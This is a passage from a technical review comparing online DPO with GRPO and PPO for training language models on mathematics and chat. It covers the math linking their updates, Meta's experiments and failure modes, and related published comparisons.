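A higher learning rate can make up for DPO's smaller numbers, but it can't change the pattern down each column. DPO gives the same weight to every prompt that yields a pair, while the other two give less weight to prompts with lopsided results.

### When online DPO is a policy gradient

In one case the match is complete. Let the policy write only two responses per prompt, skip the prompt if both get the same mark, and refresh the reference model before every update so that $\Delta=0$. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering correctly, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ the expected scores of correct and incorrect responses. The two marks differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the expected DPO step is

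$$2p(1-p)\cdot\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\mu_+-\mu_-)=\beta\,p(1-p)(\mu_+-\mu_-)=\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,p.$$

The last equality follows from $\nabla_\theta\,p=p\mu_+$ and $p\mu_++(1-p)\mu_-=0$. The second identity holds because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average score over all responses zero.

In expectation, this version of online DPO therefore does gradient ascent on the success rate, taking the same step as reinforcement learning that subtracts the mean reward from each reward. Dr. GRPO's expected step is also $\nabla_\theta\,p$, multiplied by $(K-1)/K$. The factor appears because each response's own reward is included in the average subtracted from it. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the learning rate absorbs this factor in practice. In this case $\beta$ only scales the step and no longer limits drift.

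Drawing the pair from a larger group changes what DPO optimizes. The more responses the policy writes, the more often a hard prompt yields a pair, and each pair has the same weight. Bay and Yearick, building on earlier work, show that GRPO with very large groups weights a small gain in the success rate $p$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, while Dr. GRPO weights it equally at every $p$. The same calculation for DPO gives $1/(p(1-p))$, so DPO maximizes the log odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A gain on a prompt with a 5% success rate then counts 5.3 times as much as a gain on one with a 50% rate, compared with 2.3 times for GRPO. With groups of eight, the figures are about 1.8 for DPO and 1.3 for GRPO. Online DPO with random pairs thus favors very hard and very easy prompts more strongly than GRPO does.

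### "Your GRPO is secretly DPO"

Several papers have derived the contrast between correct and incorrect responses from the GRPO loss. The best known is *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It argues that GRPO works because it contrasts good responses with bad ones, and that a large group isn't needed to estimate the average reward accurately. Subtracting the score of an incorrect response also reduces noise, because what two responses to the same prompt have in common partly cancels.

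To test this, they cut the group to two responses, the smallest that allows a contrast. The advantages are then +1 and −1 if the rewards differ and zero otherwise. A single pair gives a noisy estimate of how good a response is, but the expected advantages equal those from an exact mean baseline. If $p$ is the probability that a response is correct, a correct response has an expected advantage of $1-p$, because it gets +1 only when its partner is incorrect. An incorrect response gets −1 only when its partner is correct, so its expected advantage is $-p$.

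The experiments used three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics. One setup had 32 prompts per batch with groups of 16 responses to each, and the other had 256 prompts with groups of two and a learning rate eight times as high. Over ten passes through the prompts, groups of two reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, using an eighth as many responses and 21% of the training time. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models had lower average accuracy with groups of two in all 15 comparisons, while the 7-billion-parameter model did better with them in 6 out of 10.

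These runs show that GRPO keeps most of its benefit when it learns from single pairs, which removes one reason to expect online DPO to do worse, but none of them used the DPO loss. Larger groups may still help. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that models learned most from the same number of samples with the largest groups, though small groups were preferable on a low computing budget. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns against groups of two when the success rate is below 10%, because both attempts usually fail. Wu and colleagues reply that, for the same total number of attempts, many small groups find a correct answer at least as often as a few large ones if the policy improves along the way.

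*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO and DPO updates are both built from the differences $s(y_c)-s(y_r)$ with positive weights, and concludes that DPO keeps GRPO's direction while avoiding repeated sampling from the policy. The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion. If the margins differ, DPO weights some pairs more than others, and the total can point in a different direction from GRPO's. The match also depends on fresh responses, and the paper's own method samples four attempts per question from the current policy.

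### Graded rewards and the choice of pairs

A reward model returns a range of values, and here the two methods separate. For any rewards with mean $\bar r$, a policy gradient with a mean baseline is a sum over all pairs in the group:

$$\frac1K\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,s(y_i)=\frac1{K^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)\big(s(y_i)-s(y_j)\big).$$

GRPO weights each pair of responses in proportion to the difference in their rewards. When the margins are zero, DPO gives every pair the same weight, $\beta/2$, and uses only which response has the higher reward.

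If three responses have rewards of 10, 9 and 0, subtracting the mean reward gives them advantages of about +3.7, +2.7 and −6.3. DPO on all three pairs pushes the best response up twice, the worst down twice, and the middle one up once and down once. The middle response therefore gets no net push, even though its reward is nearly as high as the best one's.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation preserves the proportions within a group but discards the overall scale. In a group of two, rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so GRPO loses as much information as DPO does. Without the division, a small difference in reward would produce only a small difference in advantage. The scale matters in setups like that of Truong and colleagues, who subtract up to 0.1 from an attempt's reward for using many tools or steps. If all four attempts are correct, DPO still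 trains on the most and least efficient ones, with the same weight as if one of them had been wrong.

Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses distorts the update further. With two random responses per prompt, DPO pushes up a response at the 75th percentile of the policy's outputs half as strongly as the best possible response. With the best and worst of eight, it pushes that response up only 13% as strongly as the best possible one, because a 75th-percentile response is rarely the best of eight. This problem doesn't arise with a verifier, since all correct responses tie for first place.

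*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ranks training losses by how much information about the reward they require. PPO needs the reward values themselves, while DPO needs only preferences. The squared loss that Shi and colleagues used in place of PPO falls between the two because it needs the differences between reward values. A method can therefore train on pairs without discarding the size of the difference.

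Learning only from the order is not necessarily a defect. A reward model's ranking may be more trustworthy than its exact scores. And when the two responses are random and the reference is refreshed, DPO raises the policy's chance of beating its own current responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves a related result for IPO. When trained on fresh pairs judged by a preference model, IPO optimizes for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

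### A fixed reference and the KL penalty

If the reference model stays frozen, margins build up during training and DPO weights the pairs less evenly. The loss then concentrates on pairs where the policy has learned the wrong preference or none. GRPO's weights depend only on how many responses were correct, regardless of how likely the policy already is to write each one. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) describes this as a flaw in GRPO.

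A frozen reference also brings back the constraint on drift, but not in the form that reinforcement learning uses. A KL penalty lowers each response's reward by $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the sum over pairs, the weight on a correct and an incorrect response therefore changes as follows:

$$\text{policy gradient with KL: }\;1-\beta\Delta\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\;\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=1-\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

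With $\beta=0.1$, the policy gradient widens the margin until it reaches 10 and narrows it if it is larger. DPO keeps widening the margin because its weight shrinks but never reaches zero. DPO would have a stopping point too if a judge picked the winner at random with Bradley-Terry odds. The KL penalty also acts between two correct responses, keeping their relative probabilities close to the reference model's. DPO with a verifier never compares two correct responses, so it can't directly stop the policy from settling on one of them.

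The methods can therefore end up in different places even with perfect optimization. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes GRPO without clipping, using a fixed reference and solving each round exactly. The policy's success rate $p$ settles where

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\Big),$$

if one leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ordinary objective has the same solution without the square root. Suppose the reference model succeeds 20% of the time and $\beta=1$. The best policy for the ordinary objective then succeeds 40% of the time, and GRPO's settles at 68%, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the reward relative to the penalty. Online DPO with a verifier would keep climbing toward 100%. Such a strong penalty is unusual, however, and at $\beta=0.1$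 all three end above 99.9%.

### Clipping and response length

Clipping starts to matter when the trainer makes several updates on one batch. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, it removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20%. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) treats such limits as a way to keep updates stable when the samples no longer come from the current policy.

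Only the sigmoid limits DPO's update, and it responds to the total change over both responses, whereas GRPO's clipping applies to each token separately. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO weight falls from 0.050 to 0.025 at a margin of 11. For two 300-token responses, an average change of about 1.8% per token is enough to reach that margin, though clipping would allow changes that small. If a single token became ten times as likely, which clipping would stop, the DPO weight would fall only from 0.050 to 0.044.

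Response length causes another mismatch. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all tokens, so each token in a pair has the same weight. The original GRPO gives less weight to each token of a longer response, so the two updates differ in direction even with binary rewards and zero margins. Many current GRPO runs avoid this. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), the standard loss in common training packages divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which weights them all equally.

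### Credit for individual tokens

GRPO and DPO both apply a single weight to a whole response, whereas PPO's value network makes it possible to judge each token. Suppose a solution has four steps and ends with a wrong answer. Before each step, the value network predicts a success rate of 50%, 60%, 80% and 10%, so the third step contains the mistake. The advantages, without discounting ($\gamma=1$), are:

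| Step | PPO, $\lambda=0$ | PPO, $\lambda=1$ | Dr. GRPO, half the group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

With $\lambda=0$, PPO rewards the two good steps and penalizes the mistake. With $\lambda=1$, it penalizes the good steps about as much as Dr. GRPO does. So PPO's benefit here depends on both a suitable $\lambda$ and an accurate value network.

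Applying one weight to a whole response assigns credit correctly on average, because a useful step appears more often in correct responses than in incorrect ones. Training on many samples therefore makes that step more likely. If the two responses in a DPO pair begin with the same words, the scores of those words cancel exactly. But whole-response weights add noise to the update, and the noise grows with the number of steps that didn't affect the outcome.

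Truong and colleagues tested a remedy within DPO. Their agents answer questions by planning, searching the web and running code over several turns. Besides comparing whole attempts, their method matches similar steps from the better and the worse attempt and applies the DPO loss to each matched pair. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the accuracy on two search benchmarks and one test of general assistants was:

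| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole attempts | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% |
| DPO on whole attempts and matched steps | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% |

Giving extra weight to the pairs that the policy found hardest raised the last row to 81.6%, 81.5% and 41.7%. Comparing individual steps clearly helped DPO. But Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such agents, gives every step in an attempt the same reward, so step-level credit can't explain why it beat DPO that compared whole attempts. The gap also shows that the shared direction in their theorem guarantees little in practice.

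### Combining the losses

If GRPO and DPO push in similar directions with different weights, a trainer can also add them together, as Meta's team did in one trial. The team also tried GroupDPO, which applies the DPO loss to every correct-incorrect pair in a group. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) adds a DPO term for every pair in the group whose rewards differ by more than a set amount. It divides log-probabilities by response length and adjusts the strength of the DPO term during training to keep its share of the total loss within a target range.

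They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, in groups of eight. On new GSM8K problems the DPO term made no real difference, with changes of at most 0.2 points on the first attempt. On harder benchmarks it helped:

| First-attempt accuracy | GRPO | With DPO term |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23, Qwen2.5-3B | 30.9% | 32.8% |
| AMC23, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 47.8% |
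| AMC23, Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 35.0% |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4% | 30.2% |
| LiveMathBench, Gemma-3-4B | 13.9% | 15.8% |

Yari and Koto argue that GRPO wastes information by reducing a group's many pairwise comparisons to one number per response, and that it penalizes each wrong response too weakly when most are wrong. By the algebra above, neither point holds for binary rewards. The GRPO update already equals a sum over all correct-incorrect pairs, and with one correct response and seven wrong ones, DPO on all pairs divides the penalty among the wrong ones in the same way. The extra term can still contribute weights that depend on the margin, a different treatment of length, and a different use of graded rewards. This experiment had graded rewards because it also rewarded correct formatting and well-calibrated confidence. The gains are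 real for these models, but the experiment doesn't show which of these differences produced them.

Other hybrids use a pairwise loss when GRPO provides no learning signal. *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization* (2025) contrasts the failures with a reference answer when every response in a group fails, and otherwise uses ordinary GRPO. *MulFeRL* (2026) gives the policy verbal feedback on failed attempts and, when a later attempt succeeds, pairs that success with the preceding failure. Bay and Yearick calculate from Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong, leaving GRPO with no signal.

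## Meta's comparison of DPO and GRPO on freshly sampled responses

If online DPO and GRPO update the policy in nearly the same direction, they should produce models of similar quality. Lanchantin and colleagues released the most direct test of this in June 2025 and revised it that September. They trained the same starting model with each loss on responses the current policy had just written, using the same pool of prompts and source of rewards. They also varied how often DPO got new responses, to see how recent those responses need to be.

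### The set-up

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. For mathematics, the team used NuminaMath, a large public collection of problems. They removed proofs, which a program can't easily check; multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess correctly; and synthetic problems, whose listed answers may be wrong. They set aside 1,980 of the remaining 261,440 problems for validation and another 1,980 for testing. The verifier compared final answers and treated 2/4 and 0.5 as the same number.

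For chat, Meta's researchers used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An openly available reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. GRPO learned directly from the scores, while DPO learned from pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Training ran for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so the policy saw each prompt about 48 times.

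The team ran DPO with synchronization intervals $s$ of ∞, 100, 10 and 1 on mathematics and ∞, 10, 5 and 1 on chat, where $s=100$ was too unstable. They ran GRPO only at $s=1$ to avoid relying on the probability ratio $\rho_t$, which PPO uses to correct for slightly old samples. The proof that this correction works assumes a separate advantage for each token, so it doesn't cover GRPO, which gives the whole response one advantage. With one update per batch, clipping never took effect. The team left out the divisions by response length and by standard deviation, so their GRPO is essentially Dr. GRPO with a small KL penalty.

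### The mathematics results

The team tested the models on Math500 (500 competition problems), the held-out NuminaMath problems and AMC23 (a small set from a 2023 American competition). The table gives accuracy in percent, with the reported standard errors in brackets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
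| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on all three tests. Offline DPO improved on the starting model by about half as much as online DPO did.

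Among the runs that refreshed the generator, the interval between refreshes made no consistent difference. Refreshing every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing after every update, and $s=10$ did worse than $s=100$ on two of the three tests. Staler responses are unlikely to be better, so the differences between these rows are probably noise.

The algebra predicts the near-tie with GRPO because, at $s=1$, the team also refreshed the reference model at every update, which keeps DPO's margins at zero.

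The gap between offline DPO and the rest is harder to interpret because the semi-online and online runs updated their reference model along with the generator, while the offline run kept its original reference. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the updated reference. This doesn't affect the chat runs, which all kept the reference frozen.

### What the errors measure

The standard errors come from testing each trained model on every problem 50 times, with a different random seed each time. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the table doesn't show how likely a second run of online DPO would be to score a point higher or lower on Math500.

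The errors are also about as large as the expected spread between single passes through the test. If they measure that spread, the error of the 50-pass average is about seven times smaller, or 0.2 points on Math500. Online DPO's 0.6-point lead over GRPO would then be a real difference between these two models on these problems, but it wouldn't show that DPO is the better method.

The team's other runs give a rough idea of the noise in training. GRPO with 4, 8 and 12 responses per prompt scored 55.7%, 58.1% and 57.6% on Math500. (The table above uses the best of the three.) The half-point drop from 8 to 12 is about as large as the gap between GRPO and online DPO.

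*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) measured this kind of variation by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with 20 variants of DPO, five times each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only one variant differed significantly from plain DPO, and it was worse. The paper also reports an error of 0.57 points for the accuracy of its GRPO-trained model. Meta used different models and harder problems, but if its runs varied by a similar amount, chance alone could easily produce the differences between online DPO and GRPO.

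### The chat results

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o, judged the chat responses on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval gives the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's response to a GPT-4 model's, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard uses more difficult requests. The paper's main table of these results appears to have two columns under the wrong headings: a later table gives online DPO's AlpacaEval result under GPT-4o as 62.8%, a number that the main table lists under Arena-Hard. With the columns put right, the results are:

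| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

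Fresh samples helped much more here than in mathematics. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, with the same frozen reference model in both runs.

Online DPO also beat GRPO on three of the four measures, but "similar" describes the two less well here than in mathematics. On AlpacaEval, online DPO leads by 7.9 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, about five times the combined standard error, and by 3.7 points with GPT-4o, less than twice the combined error. The Arena-Hard results are weak evidence for either loss because online DPO leads by 5.1 points with GPT-4-1106 but GRPO leads by 3.9 points with GPT-4o, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case.

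These intervals don't account for variation between training runs either. The $s=10$ run scores 7.4 points below the $s=1$ run on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, but 0.7 points below it with GPT-4-1106, so gaps of this size occur even between two versions of DPO.

### Longer answers and lost mathematics

Some of the chat gains probably come from qualities that the reward model and the judges score highly but users wouldn't value. Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores, and responses generally grew longer during the online and semi-online runs. To address this, the team chose the saved model from each run with the highest length-adjusted reward on about 470 held-out prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also adjust their scores for length or style.

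Even so, the AlpacaEval scores look suspiciously high. With GPT-4o as judge, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with online DPO scored 62.8%, against 43.5% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size. On Arena-Hard, the larger model led by 56.4 to 50.4. The team also tested models on the task they hadn't been trained for, and found that chat training made the smaller model worse at mathematics. They then trained models on both tasks, either one after the other or together, always with online DPO. The chat columns use GPT-4o as judge.

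| Online DPO training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on mathematics and chat together kept nearly all of the mathematics gain and slightly improved the chat scores. Oddly, training on mathematics after chat raised the AlpacaEval score by nine points. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this happened because the chat benchmarks include mathematics and code questions, for which a verifier gives a better training signal than a reward model. The high AlpacaEval score for chat after mathematics may simply be due to more data, since that run used 100,000 chat prompts and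 the original chat run used only 1,000.

The team had no compute left to repeat these runs with GRPO, so nobody knows whether GRPO would have lost as much mathematical ability. But online DPO can evidently handle both kinds of reward in one batch. It turns them all into preference pairs, so nobody has to decide how many reward-model points a correct answer is worth.

### Three attempts to improve the loss

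To make use of the responses that online DPO discards, the team tried GroupDPO on mathematics. If $m$ responses are correct and $n$ are incorrect, it averages the DPO loss over all $mn$ possible pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GroupDPO}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{c=1}^{m}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_c,y_r).$$

Using extra pairs made no substantial difference compared with a single random pair. A random pair gives the same update on average, so the extra pairs can only reduce noise, and with 64 prompts in each batch there may have been little noise left to remove.

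Next they added GRPO's loss, multiplied by 0.01 or 0.001, to GroupDPO's. Again, neither the reward on validation problems nor the variety of the model's outputs changed much. The small multipliers may be the reason. The two losses also update the model in similar directions, so the second had little to add.

The third attempt added a term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen response, but this brought no benefit either. Dividing the term by response length favored short responses and made training less stable.

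Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on two of these points in *GroupDPO*. They compared DPO on single pairs with several losses that use whole groups, including the average over all pairs. The group losses did better both offline and online, and the imitation term was critical for stability and performance. Their online runs trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a verifier, much like Meta's.

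The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Leng and colleagues started from a base model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions and may have needed the imitation term more. They also divided each response's log-probability by its length and set $\beta=5$. For a 500-token response, that has the same effect as $\beta=0.01$ in the ordinary loss, a tenth of what Meta used for mathematics. So Meta's null results are a good guide to its own recipe but may not apply to others.

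### How the runs failed

The online DPO results depend on settings that the team found by watching training collapse. In one kind of collapse, the policy started writing very short answers, and its accuracy dropped with their length. This was more likely in the online mathematics runs when the team kept the reference model frozen or made training faster.

The cause seems to be the early data. At the start of training, the policy's shorter responses were more often correct than its longer ones, so the chosen responses tended to be short. A policy can learn brevity from such pairs more easily than it can learn mathematics. In stable runs this effect was temporary, and responses gradually became longer.

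Refreshing the reference model helps, which is surprising because it loosens the constraint on how far the policy can drift. One possible explanation, which the team didn't test, is that a few pairs the policy gets badly wrong can dominate an update when large margins have built up under a frozen reference. On chat, where rewards were graded and favored length, the frozen reference caused no such collapse.

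Another problem was a loss of variety, which the team measured by the *entropy* of the next-token distribution. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. It fell sharply in the mathematics runs with both online DPO and GRPO, and less in the chat runs. A policy that writes nearly the same solution every time gives either method little to learn from. Measured entropy did not fall with offline DPO, but the team measured it on the training responses. For offline DPO, these came from the original model, so the measurement would have missed any collapse in the trained policy.

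Meta's researchers tried to prevent the fall in entropy by rewarding entropy directly, at four different strengths, but couldn't keep it stable. So online DPO has the same weakness as GRPO.

DPO runs also diverged suddenly, and here the optimizer was part of the problem. Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes, moves each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

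where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-3}$ and a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ both move the weight by about $\eta$. Adam therefore takes nearly full-sized steps even when the gradient is tiny and mostly noise. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, the larger gradient still produces a step of $0.91\,\eta$, but the smaller one produces only $0.01\,\eta$.

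Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ made the mathematics runs more stable but slowed learning, which a higher learning rate can offset. For chat, the team kept $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and instead limited the gradient's overall size more tightly.

This fix slightly complicates the comparison with GRPO. All runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Using the same rate for both methods is fair when Adam cancels out the scale of the gradient, but with a large $\epsilon$ the size of the updates depends on that scale again, and DPO's gradients are smaller than GRPO's for the same responses. The shared rate may not have been the best one for either method.

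### Missing comparisons and later tests

The experiment covers one model at one size. Mathematics responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, and the prompt didn't ask for a separate thinking stage, so the results may not carry over to models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. The team also didn't run PPO, which matters most for long reasoning, where PPO's value network is most likely to help. GRPO was run only on strictly current samples, so the sweep over $s$ shows that DPO tolerates old responses but not whether GRPO does too.

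The closest independent check on the chat result comes from Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*. They trained the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both losses, each on responses written before training and on responses refreshed about every 32 updates. A reward model picked the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO and DPO both learned from these two alone. On AlpacaEval, adjusted for length and with GPT-4.1 as judge, the win rates were:

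| Loss | Responses written before training | Responses refreshed during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.1% |

Refreshing the responses added 6.9 points with DPO and 9.5 with GRPO. Switching between the two losses changed the score by 0.1 points on refreshed responses and 2.6 on old ones. This is one of the cleanest published separations of the effects of response freshness and the loss, and it supports the view that stale data is the main problem.

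Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not test GRPO at its best. In a group of two, GRPO cannot use the other six responses or the size of the reward gap. Without the length adjustment, DPO led 23.0% to 18.8%, and its responses were about 20% longer. Both runs were also semi-online by Meta's definition. Liu and colleagues had found that sampling at every update was slower and gave worse results.

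Their main proposal casts some doubt on why fresh samples help. They kept the old responses, limited how much any single token could contribute to the loss, and copied the policy's weights into the reference model just before every update, so the reference was always one step behind. Offline DPO then reached 24.8%, about the same as online DPO, and most of the improvement came from the moving reference. Copying the weights every 1,024 steps worked much worse, so the schedule matters, but the result still strengthens the suspicion that the moving reference contributed to Meta's mathematics gap. It can't explain Meta's chat gap, because the reference didn't move in that comparison.

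In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested PPO, which Meta left out, alongside DPO and GRPO. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 7,500 WildChat prompts with a reward model, both with and without written reasoning before the answer. GRPO gave the best results overall. One chat benchmark compares responses with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and scores them from −100 to 100. The average scores over eight pairs of starting model and response format were −49 for DPO, −40 for PPO and −32 for GRPO. PPO scored slightly higher than GRPO in two of the eight.

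Bhaskar and colleagues call their DPO "on-policy", but they sampled all the pairs from the initial model before DPO training began, a setup Meta calls offline. Their result agrees with Meta's finding that offline DPO falls well short of GRPO, but it doesn't compare online DPO with GRPO. It does suggest that PPO has no general advantage over GRPO on chat, so adding PPO to Meta's chat experiment might not have changed the conclusions much.

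Online DPO did less well in image generation. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) adapts both losses to discrete flow models, which refine all parts of an output over many steps instead of writing them in order. When trained on a score for how much people like an image, online DPO improved faster than GRPO at first, then declined steadily after 700 steps. GRPO didn't decline, even though it had no KL penalty to stabilize it. The decline may come from an approximation in the DPO loss that language models don't need, but it resembles the sudden failures in Meta's DPO runs. Online DPO would have won a comparison that stopped at step 500 and lost one that ran much longer.

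## Other comparisons on mathematics and code

Online DPO nearly tied GRPO on mathematics in Meta's tests, but in most other tests with verifiable rewards, DPO finished behind PPO or GRPO. However, most of those tests trained DPO on older responses than Meta did, because the researchers collected new pairs once per round, or only once before training.

### Online-DPO-R1

In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward could teach a base model to reason at length. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked whether simpler methods would work too. Their February project, Online-DPO-R1, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model for mathematics, and used prompts from NuminaMath and the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

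In each round, the latest policy wrote several responses to each prompt, a rule-based check scored them, and the trainer paired the best with the worst. The team ran several rounds of this iterative DPO. They also trained a PPO model from the same base and tried rejection sampling, which trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses and ignores the rest. The model card for RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5-7B-DPO*, one of the models they released, gives these accuracies in percent:

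| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 30.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 20.0 | 77.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
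| Supervised fine-tuning, then iterative DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 |

PPO beat iterative DPO by 4.8 points on average, but more than two thirds of that lead comes from AIME 2024, an olympiad-level contest with only 30 problems. PPO solved 13 of them and DPO solved 8. DPO's eight may all be among PPO's 13, which would leave five problems that only PPO solved. If two equally good models differed on five problems, the same model would solve all five about 6% of the time. On the other four tests, PPO led by an average of 1.9 points.

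Another pair of runs makes luck a less convincing explanation. The code repository for RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1* includes results for DPO and PPO trained only on MATH problems. PPO scored higher on all five tests, by 3.5 to 10 points, and averaged 50.5% to DPO's 44.1%. The team concluded that DPO was worse than PPO in this setting. Adding the NuminaMath prompts raised DPO's average by 2.9 points and PPO's by 1.3, so DPO may simply need more prompts.

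DPO matched PPO's average only when it started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven because the PPO run started from the base model and might also have gained from fine-tuning. DPO led by 7.7 points on OlympiadBench, while PPO solved four more AIME problems.

In March 2025, another team reached a more favorable conclusion about iterative DPO with the same base model. They found that a single round of training on the model's own responses, filtered almost entirely by whether the answer was correct, greatly improved the model. They reported that after several rounds, their final model, DPO-VP, performed as well as models trained with reinforcement learning and took less computation to train.

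Whether DPO appears to match PPO depends heavily on which PPO model it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues called their DPO model nearly equal to Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which other researchers had trained with supervised fine-tuning and PPO. Their DPO model was 1.9 points behind Eurus-2-7B-PRIME and 4.8 points behind the PPO model that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves.

### DPO beside six other methods

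In April 2025, Xiong, Yao and colleagues compared iterative DPO with six other methods in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, again starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and using NuminaMath prompts. One was Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method that gives each correct response a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, without subtracting the group's average. They also tried rejection sampling with two additions from PPO, the probability ratio $\rho_t$ and clipping.

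They tuned the settings of every method and measured accuracy over 16 responses to each problem. They left out AIME 2024 because its results had been very noisy in early runs. The main results, in percent, were:

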